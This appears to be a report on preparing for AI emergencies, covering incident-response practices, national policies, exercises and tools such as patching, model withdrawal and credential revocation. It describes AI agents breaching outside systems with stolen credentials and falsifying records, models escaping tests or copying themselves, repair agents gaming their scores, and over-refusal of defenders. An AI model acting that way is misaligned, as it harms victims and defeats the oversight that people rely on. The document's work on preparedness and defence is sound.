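CISA held the US government's first AI incident exercise in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek, more than 50 experts met at a Microsoft facility in Virginia to rehearse incidents that threatened an AI system, other systems it enabled or the information stored on them. CISA held a second exercise that year and published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about such attacks. These exercises are a reason to trust the playbook for the more familiar problem of attacks on AI systems, but they did not test how to respond to an attack by an AI system.

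### Advice for victims

The practices also leave out most of the organisations that agents have harmed, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour that four leading AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of them reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

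His complaint is partly unfair, because practice 8 advises developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But a developer can do that only after it notices the incident. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent breached a government health portal. Organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim notified that late would have had six days to save its earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm its model's breaches in May, and by then such records would have been gone.

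The article recommends that companies keep logs longer, give each agent its own short-lived password and make sure AI developers know whom to contact. These are sensible precautions, even though the author's company sells security services. They would also help against an agent that an attacker has hijacked, a case the official definition excludes.

### When failures are faster than people

On 2 November NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the workshop it had held in May for more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. In the report, participants warn that AI failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST's notice announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring, evidence and the division of responsibilities among the areas for future work.

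MeriTalk reports that NIST may split the revised guide in two, with one part covering attacks on AI systems and a possible second part covering misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines for this work. Workshop participants also wanted contracts to specify who must report an incident and hand over evidence, since a model's developer, a cloud company and a reseller may each hold part of the record. Such clauses are among the easiest preparations to make, because a buyer can add them when renewing a contract.

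If people are too slow to respond, they have to decide beforehand what a machine should do. The ten practices include a policy that sets out responses to defined situations, with automatic enforcement. The difficulty is that most alarms are false. If r is the share of alarms that are real, H the harm that an immediate stop prevents and C the cost of a needless stop, then stopping on every alarm is worthwhile when

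r × H > (1 − r) × C

Automatic shutdown is easier to justify for agents in training than for models that the public depends on, because false alarms cost less. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 1% of alarms are real and that needlessly stopping a test costs $50,000. Automatic stops are then worthwhile if each stop after a real alarm prevents more than about $5 million of harm. If a needless stop instead shuts down a public service that banks and hospitals use, at a cost of $5 million, each stop after a real alarm must prevent almost $500 million of harm.

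### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, on 4 October 2026. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that gives the task force 120 days to send the president a report, so it is due about 1 February 2027. The report's subjects include risks to energy, finance and the water supply, and whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches.

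STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will consider how the government could respond better under its existing powers. None of these reports describes a team that would act in an emergency or an official to call first.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The task force could still shorten the decision lag, because its members include the vice-president, the defence secretary and the head of the agency setting up the AI reserve. Officials who have already worked together would waste less time finding one another. But in the Crimson Contagion exercise, the health department was formally in charge and could neither direct other departments nor pay them for their help. A task force that only writes recommendations may have the same problem.

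### Reporting deadlines in Europe and the United States

Governments have made more progress on requiring companies to report incidents than on deciding how to respond to them. A report is useful in an emergency only if the agency that receives it can act on it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, treats formal notification of the authorities as separate from response.

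The EU sets its deadlines in a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though withdrawal has little effect once people have downloaded the weights.

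The code's reporting period starts when a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. If the five-day limit had applied, the report would have been due on 25 July, long after the attack was over. Better monitoring could have led to a report nine days earlier, while a shorter deadline would have saved at most five days.

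Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law with a 72-hour limit takes effect in January 2027. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would apply the same limit to the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

### China's four phases

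China has added AI to the general emergency system that its officials already use for earthquakes and epidemics. The law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security risks among the dangers that need widespread monitoring. In September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, which gives China a common scale of the kind that the American agencies have deferred.

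Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They propose filling the first two phases with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that its model has become dangerously capable. During monitoring, companies that rent out computing power would also watch for a model copying itself. In the response phase, developers would suspend access to the model, and these companies could cut off its hardware.

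Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Most of their proposal would therefore make an emergency less likely without making the response faster. The proposal also depends on companies keeping their commitments. They note that none of the three Chinese companies that promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework had done so, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so they want China to make such policies compulsory.

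In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and a national cybersecurity team warned that it might delete important data after misunderstanding a user. Officials could evidently limit a tool in organisations they controlled, but they were responding to a data security concern, not an emergency, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would handle one.

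### Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has some of the strongest technical staff of any government body that studies AI. It tests frontier models and publishes research, but it cannot order a company to stop a model. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has concluded that the government is not equipped to respond to an AI emergency. The centre wants ministers to have powers to demand information from AI companies and restrict access to their models.

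As a fallback, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 when existing law may be too slow or too weak. They did not use this power even for COVID-19, and Parliament passed a separate law instead. In an AI emergency lasting days, officials would have to draft unfamiliar regulations and show that the legal conditions were met while the damage continued. The institute could advise them on the model but would have to leave any action to others.

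Australia is debating whether AI needs its own crisis plan. The government's general framework assigns ministers and agencies to different kinds of crisis. Supporters of a separate plan want officials to decide beforehand who would lead and what they would ask of AI companies. One argument for relying on the general framework is that an AI failure will often look like a familiar crisis, such as a power cut or a cyberattack. That is a good argument about the consequences, but an electricity regulator cannot easily get a foreign developer to stop its model.

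### Exercises with European officials

The most informative public exercises so far took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran a session in each country with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes them. In a table-top exercise, people talk through an imaginary crisis without moving any staff or equipment. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

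In the first round of the crisis, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials had some influence over its developer, but acting against the company meant admitting their own failure and damaging a national asset. In the second round, a competing open-weight model appeared with equal abilities and few safeguards, and influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

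Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold. They had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and relied on its developer's account. They also did not know which parts of their critical infrastructure were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly. Participants found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

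Agreed thresholds, independent experts and prior reviews of infrastructure would address the first three problems, and all must exist before the crisis. This gives only modest support to the argument for readiness, because the designers chose a scenario in which the government depended on the developer, and they did not run a comparison group with thresholds to see whether it decided sooner. COVID-19 also showed that a threshold is useful only if officials can measure whether it has been reached.

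The scenario was about criminals misusing a model, so the sessions did not test a control incident, in which the developer may not know what its own agents are doing. Exercises also help only if someone acts on the results, and Britain mostly failed to act on those of its 2016 influenza exercise.

### The companies' own drills

Little is publicly known about how AI companies rehearse for emergencies. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy called for drills at least once a year. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised exercises for situations such as the theft of a model's weights or a need to pause training. Neither company appears to have published the results of its drills. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to share safety information with one another through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

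The July incident was a harsher test than any of these exercises. Any drills OpenAI had held had not taught its staff to act on the warnings that came before the breach. A drill that starts by announcing that a model has escaped would not teach this either, because it skips the warnings, just as the American influenza exercise skipped the early weeks. A more useful drill would start with a single ambiguous alert, sent without notice to whoever is on call, and measure how long the alert takes to reach someone who can stop the model.

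## General-purpose tools for AI emergencies

A shutdown switch works against very different failures because responders can stop a model without knowing why it misbehaved. Similarly, a vaccine platform lets developers build most of a vaccine before they know which virus they will face. An AI emergency may leave no time to invent a remedy, so a general tool would be even more useful than vaccine platforms were against COVID-19 in 2020.

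A tool can serve as a platform only if responders can adapt it to a new threat by changing one component, someone has already validated it, and it can be deployed widely within days. mRNA technology would not have met all three conditions in January 2020. It was easy to adapt, but no regulator had yet approved a vaccine made with it, and the first doses took most of a year to reach the public.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

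Attackers and runaway agents often get into other people's systems through software flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested whether AI systems could find and repair such flaws without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the finalists' code and logs. Most of the systems used fuzzing, which means repeatedly running a program on altered inputs until one makes it crash. Language models also read the code and wrote inputs that random changes would rarely produce, such as a valid PDF file with a fault deep inside it. A crash proves that a flaw exists and helps locate it. A language model then wrote a repair, and the system rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and usually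 ran the project's own tests. If the repair failed, the model tried again. To examine another program in the same programming language, the operator mostly needs to supply different code.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. The repairs cover 80% of the flaws found. DARPA gives this figure as 68%, which is the share of all 63 flaws.

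Some patches looked right but were wrong, and the error rates for the two highest-scoring systems were 16% and 21%. Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler coding agents on the same flaws, and experts rejected 38% and 46% of the agents' patches that had passed every automatic check. One rejected patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

Several systems also broke down during the final. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why the systems that came second and third stalled partway through. Zhang and colleagues concluded that basic techniques would have been enough for a place in the top three if the system using them had kept running. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they had some reason to stress reliability. But their point is sensible for emergencies,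 when nobody has time to fix a broken repair system.

In 2026 AI companies began giving defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. Within about a month they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations that June. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak and has promised $1 billion in subsidised access for it over six months.

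Vetted access is useful during an incident as well as before one. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that leading models were refusing requests from many defenders, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators in July. An organisation that already has approval can avoid the delay such refusals cause.

### Why patches help only where someone installs them

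Finding software flaws has become much easier than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code and reported 5,087 to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. It knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 public fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's count probably differs partly because it includes fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, had checked 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

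Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's commercial security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws, partly because they did not have to wait for an outside volunteer to accept each change.

A finished patch protects only the computers where someone installs it. One flaw may affect many products that contain the same code, and each owner has to find out whether their systems are affected. Owners also test a patch before installing it, because a change such as a stricter input check may reject something the business needs. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Tuskira that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and an installed fix in a large company. A Red Hat manager quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026)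 estimated that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Tuskira and Red Hat both sell services for this problem, so their estimates are only a rough guide.

Suppose maintainers take 14 days to write a patch, Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and companies take another 40 to install it. An AI system that wrote the patch instantly would shorten the wait from 54 days to 40, a saving of about a quarter. If a company is equally likely to install the patch on any given day, then

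share still exposed t days after the patch = e^(−t ÷ 40)

After a week, 84% of companies would still be exposed. Publishing the patch may even put them in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

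Automatic updates remove much of this delay for web browsers and phones. They are harder to use on hospital equipment or factory controls, where an untested change could cause harm. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Owners will still have to install those fixes.

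### Repairing a model's behaviour

If a model has learned to deceive its users, its developer has to train it further, because patching the software around it will not help. This training normally takes researchers many rounds of proposing a method, trying it and checking for side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this work.

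They chose ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and obeying commands hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. After a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests of the failure. For each test, the score was

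share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 85% would close 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the results from each test with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one score unimproved got zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

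The best methods reduced all ten failures and improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Most also worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because they tried about 150 methods for each failure, while the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results.

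In another experiment, more relevant to a real emergency, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. The repaired version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how well the repair worked.

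The set of tests is the main component that changes from one failure to the next, like the genetic sequence in an mRNA vaccine. Reliance on tests is also the main weakness of automated repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody has built a test for a failure, the agents have nothing to improve. In an emergency, responders might have only a few records of the strange behaviour and would first have to turn them into a reliable test. If the failure appears only after an agent has worked for days, each trial will also take days. Developers could prepare by building tests for whole families of failures, much as vaccine researchers study prototype viruses.

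A repair could also appear to work when it hasn't. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so a developer may be confident in a model that is still unsafe. The danger is smaller where good tests exist, as they did for these ten failures, but such tests are less likely to exist for a new emergency.

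### Withdrawing or restricting a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off everyone's access at once. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) also describes milder options: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling a feature such as running code, or allowing only approved customers. The choice depends on the threat, but the same controls are available for a criminal's attack and a fault in the model.

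These measures allow time for diagnosis. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) warns that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed. She recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before anyone starts using it.

Withdrawing a model has worked in practice, though not yet in a large emergency. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled customers' access. Anthropic had released the model only days before, so few businesses could have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive, so a company would probably hesitate longer. A developer also can't withdraw copies it doesn't know about. In July, OpenAI at first overlooked a version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

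Open weights remove this remedy almost completely, because the developer cannot see who is using a downloaded copy or for what, and cannot switch it off. The developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to install it. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards. A site that hosts the files can delete them, and a cloud company can close the account of a customer who misuses the model, but neither action affects copies on private machines.

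This weakness also limits what a company achieves by withdrawing its own model. An attacker who loses access can switch to an open-weight model if one is good enough for the job. Withdrawal is therefore most useful when the model itself is the source of the harm, or when no open-weight model can do the same thing yet.

### Identifying agents and revoking their credentials

An agent can do little on other people's systems without credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that show who is making a request). If each agent has its own, responders can cut off one without disturbing the rest. An identity service issues each agent a token that names it, lists what it may do and expires after a set time. To stop an agent, responders tell the service to issue it no more tokens and to cancel the current one. The procedure is the same for every agent, whatever it has done.

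A cancelled token may keep working for a while because many systems check its digital signature and expiry date without contacting the service that issued it. Microsoft's documentation gives a default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, but the agent that Microsoft saw stealing data needed only five minutes to do so. Shorter lifetimes or immediate checks would shorten this delay, but every connected system has to support them.

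Past internet emergencies suggest that revocation works quickly only where few people have to act. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and created a false one for Google. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, which protected most users without any effort from them. After the Heartbleed flaw exposed websites' secret keys in 2014, thousands of owners had to replace their own certificates. Liang Zhang, David Choffnes and colleagues found in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) that more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates had not been revoked three weeks later.

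Agents may also use credentials that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Cancelling the credentials OpenAI had issued would not have been enough there. A victim may also be unable to tell whose agents are on its website, as happened to Epoch AI. A victim in that position can block the traffic but may not know whom to ask to stop it.

### Manual fallbacks and offline backups

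Essential services can also prepare to work without the affected computers. A hospital can keep paper forms, and a power company can train staff to operate switches by hand. An offline backup is a copy of data or software kept on equipment that isn't connected to the network, so an agent that has taken over the network cannot delete it.

These measures have worked in real cyberattacks. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, long before investigators worked out how the attackers got in. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped out almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. *Wired* later reported that one copy survived in Ghana because a power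 cut had disconnected the computer that held it, which gave Maersk an offline backup by luck.

Manual work is slower, and people forget how to do it. When ransomware struck Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals returned to paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service did not recover all its servers until September. A bank that uses AI to check millions of payments a day could not hire enough people to replace it. An organisation that has maintained a fallback can start it quickly, but a government cannot spread it to other organisations during a crisis, because each one needs its own equipment and trained staff.

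### Whether AI emergencies have anything in common

The comparison with vaccines may be misleading, because AI emergencies may have no common mechanism for a general-purpose tool to target. Viruses differ, but all of them have to enter cells, and the immune system can usually learn to recognise the protein they use to do it. The mRNA platform relies on this shared biology. An AI emergency, by contrast, might begin when a criminal uses a model against hospitals, an agent escapes from a test, or a hidden fault disables the AI system that protects a power grid. In-Q-Tel, Brennen's employer and the investment firm for US intelligence agencies, reviewed 169 AI incidents reported between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. Most of the incidents were not emergencies, but the finding suggests that a tool built against attackers would miss many kinds of failure.

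However, responders don't always have to treat the cause. Clean water prevents cholera and hepatitis A, although a bacterium causes one and a virus the other. Harm from AI likewise tends to pass through a few common points, mainly software, credentials and computing power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited weak software, used stolen credentials and ran on OpenAI's computers, so a strong enough defence at any of these points could have stopped or limited the attack.

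This reply is convincing for attacks on computer systems, but less so for harm that passes through people. If a model has already explained how to make a dangerous pathogen, revoking its credentials does not take the explanation back. In that case, the useful common points are outside computing, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Fraud is an intermediate case. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The criminal had deceived people, but the money still had to pass through the bank's computers.

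Open weights weaken control over computing power more than they weaken the other two defenses, patching software and revoking credentials. Both remain useful against an open-weight model on a private computer, because the model still needs a software flaw or a valid login to get into a hospital's network.

The table applies to an emergency that damages computer systems or works through them. Withdrawal comes closest to passing all three tests, but only for models that a developer hosts itself.

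| Candidate | Adapts by changing one component | Validated beforehand | Deployable widely within days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Mostly: supply different code | Partly: good competition results, but some wrong patches | No, except where updates are automatic |
| Repair of model behaviour | Only if a test for the failure exists | Partly: ten known failures, mostly in small models | Possibly for hosted models; no for open-weight models |
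| Withdrawal or restriction | Yes: choose the model, users or features to block | Partly: used in 2026, but not in a large emergency | Yes for hosted models; no for open-weight models |
| Revoking credentials | Yes, if responders can identify the agent | Yes for ordinary accounts; little evidence for agents | Only where systems already support it |
| Manual fallbacks and offline backups | Yes: little or nothing to change | Yes, in several cyberattacks | Only where organisations have maintained them |

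## Building and maintaining readiness for AI emergencies

Since 2024, researchers have published several proposals for what governments and companies should set up before an AI emergency. Most of the proposed measures are familiar, such as drills, contact points and clear lines of authority. Keeping them useful may be harder than setting them up, because AI changes so fast that some could lose most of their value within a year.

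### What the main proposals would buy

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, that the US government should prepare for AI threats as it does for terrorism and pandemics, even though it doesn't know what form a threat will take or when it will come. They examined three scenarios: a model that escapes its developer's control while speeding up AI research, a foreign state that steals a model's weights, and a published model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In the first, the government has 48 hours to halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring experts together. Some of the company's employees in this scenario saw the danger coming but did not know whom to call.

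Two larger proposals followed in 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, dealt only with cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered national security risks from AI more broadly.

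| Proposal | What it would buy | Who would own it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Regular interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline, resident inspectors, an emergency unit | Federal agencies, including the new unit | Regular emergency drills |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Shared warning signs, escalation protocols, fast containment measures | Developers, governments and AI safety institutes, each for its own part | Developers' exercises and more reliable benchmarks |
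| Egan and colleagues (CNAS) | A larger federal centre of AI expertise, policy playbooks, an incident review board | The centre, alongside a working group led from the White House | Exercises with companies, and reviews after incidents |

Egan and colleagues propose a budget of $59.2 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests frontier models. CAISI received $10 million to $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The proposed budget includes $34.2 million for 100 staff at $342,000 each, including overheads, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The total is about 0.05% of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. Because the money would mostly pay for evaluating models, and none of the 100 posts is specifically for emergency response, the total is not an estimate of what emergency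 readiness would cost.

All three proposals include exercises, better information from companies and safe channels for employees who want to report a danger. They differ on how closely the government should oversee the companies. Wasil and colleagues would station auditors at the companies, as the government stations inspectors at nuclear plants. Egan and colleagues would keep information-sharing voluntary but have a mandatory scheme ready in case the voluntary one fails. Somani and colleagues ask governments to consider mandatory reporting.

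The Hugging Face breach supports the case for inspectors. OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents two weeks before the attack, but the company did not understand what the warning meant. Even a company with a legal duty to report dangers cannot report one it has not recognised. An inspector with access to the alerts would have reviewed them a second time, though inspectors can also misjudge alerts.

Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale that could fill this gap. Its fourth level lists widespread incidents in deployed systems, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face breach would be hard to place on this scale. The agents did some harm and falsified some records, but they came from a test rather than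 a deployed product, so two officials could reasonably choose different levels.

Testing whole countries is harder still. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria that include an emergency plan covering AI, coordination between agencies, exercises since 2024 and reviews after incidents. As with the Global Health Security Index, a good score would not show that a country responds faster. A better test would measure how long a call to the hotline takes to reach someone who can order a model stopped.

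### Preparations that go out of date

Some preparations depend on how a particular model works, such as a detector tuned to its behaviour, tests for its known faults and a guide to its controls. Much of this work becomes useless when developers replace the model. Other preparations, such as a list of whom to call, work about as well with the next model.

As with vaccine doses, the yearly cost of maintaining a stock is its value multiplied by the share lost each year. The table compares two stocks that each cost $40 million to build. The rates of loss are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI.

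| | Tools tied to one model | Slow-ageing assets |
|---|---|---|
| Share lost each year | 80% | 10% |
| Yearly upkeep | $32 million | $4 million |
| Value left after two years without upkeep | $1.6 million | $32.4 million |
| Stock that $8 million a year can maintain | $10 million | $80 million |

With a fixed budget, a government can maintain eight times as much slow-ageing stock as tools tied to one model. It should therefore buy those tools only if each dollar's worth would do more than eight times as much good in an emergency. A detector for a model that most hospitals use may be one such tool. The slow-ageing stock also survives neglect much better, and governments tend to neglect preparations between crises.

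The best preparations for an AI emergency are useful whatever the model does. Examples include a telephone number for a developer's on-call team and an agreement that lets outside investigators in without a week of negotiation. Logs record what an agent did even if nobody has seen that type of agent before. Drills teach people to make decisions with little information, though new staff need drills of their own. If the owner of a hospital system repairs a software flaw, later models cannot exploit it either, but each new version of the software may bring new flaws.

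Political changes can make these assets outdated faster than technological changes do. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues based some of their ideas on the US AI Safety Institute and on reporting rules from an executive order by President Biden. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and that June his administration turned the institute into CAISI, with a different mission. His administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents. Egan and colleagues want a stronger board for AI to succeed it.

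Other preparations decayed because nobody renewed them. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years. Two useful laws lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed either a month later. One let the president demand information from industry for national defence, and the other protected companies that shared cyber threat data with the government.

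A loss of 10% a year is therefore probably optimistic for anything that depends on one agency or one executive order. Governments can reduce the risk by keeping contacts and agreements in several organisations and giving each plan an owner and a date for its next revision.

### Lead time as a budget

Egan and colleagues describe a regular pattern in which a new ability appears first in frontier models and soon afterwards in cheaper, foreign or open-weight ones. While only a few companies have it, they can restrict who uses it. Once an open-weight model has it, nobody can take it back. The time in between is a budget that defenders can spend on preparations:

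days left = lag + early warning − time to recognise the danger and decide

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap on an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months for two models.

Suppose the lag is 120 days, defenders get no early warning, and officials take 30 days to recognise the danger and decide what to do. That leaves 90 days, which the table compares with the time various preparations take.

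| Preparation | Time needed | Possible in 90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order from CISA to federal civilian agencies | Two days to comply, in a 2024 case | Yes |
| Writing and installing a software patch | 54 days on average in the earlier example, or three to five months by one estimate for large companies | For many owners |
| Hiring outside experts by a faster route | Three to six months | At best, just |
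| Obtaining a Secret clearance | Typically several months | Probably not |
| Investigating a major cyber incident | About 11 months after the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud | No |
| Making an ordinary federal regulation | Two to three years | No |

Any preparation that takes longer than the time available to respond must be finished or well under way before the dangerous ability appears. Officials should grant experts security clearances, give agencies legal powers and set up an investigation board now, even though they don't know what they will need them for. They can leave patches for specific flaws until the flaws are known. Patching cannot wait long after that, because in the earlier example about 15% of companies would still be exposed on day 90.

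Congress can sometimes act faster than the table suggests. In March 2020 it passed the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, little more than a week after negotiations began. But the emergency was already obvious by then, whereas the budget is meant for acting before an emergency begins.

The time officials spend deciding leaves less time to respond. In the 180 days the White House took to produce its AI Action Plan in 2025, the length of software task that leading models could complete nearly tripled. Early warning adds time. For example, early access to Mythos Preview let some organisations start repairing their software before any open-weight developer had caught up.

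Four months is an uncertain basis for a plan. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months, and its *Open-weight models* describes a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The margins of error are also wide. The average gap in Epoch AI's data was eight points, but the range for Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model, spanned eleven points, from 148 to 159. Public tests may also understate the gap if developers tune open-weight models to do well on them.

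Even if the four-month average were exact, it would be a poor deadline, because preparation that takes four months will be late half the time if the lag is as likely to be shorter as longer. A general index is also a weak guide to when a particular dangerous ability will spread. A cautious planner would plan around the low end of the estimates and use any extra time for improvements.

Some emergencies leave no time to prepare. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the lag before others can use the model falls to the time the theft takes. Outsiders also don't get months to prepare for a control incident with an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

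### Who pays for capacity that may stay idle

A company that builds emergency capacity pays for it now, while much of the benefit goes to others. Hugging Face would have gained from better monitoring at OpenAI but had no way to buy it. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little on this capacity, for much the same reason that they underfund basic research.

Public funding can correct this, but it has been unreliable in the United States. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute was awarded another $10 million from a government technology fund that usually requires repayment within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of that money and repaid 20% of it, so a loan was funding part of the country's standing AI expertise. For the next year, the Senate proposed $6 million for CAISI. By comparison, Britain gave its own institute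 $88 million.

A levy would charge the industry that creates the risk. American banks already pay premiums for deposit insurance, and owners of nuclear plants pay fees towards federal emergency planning around their sites. The levy would be small. Egan and colleagues note that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, and less than two cents on every $100 of that would have covered the $59.2 million proposed for CAISI.

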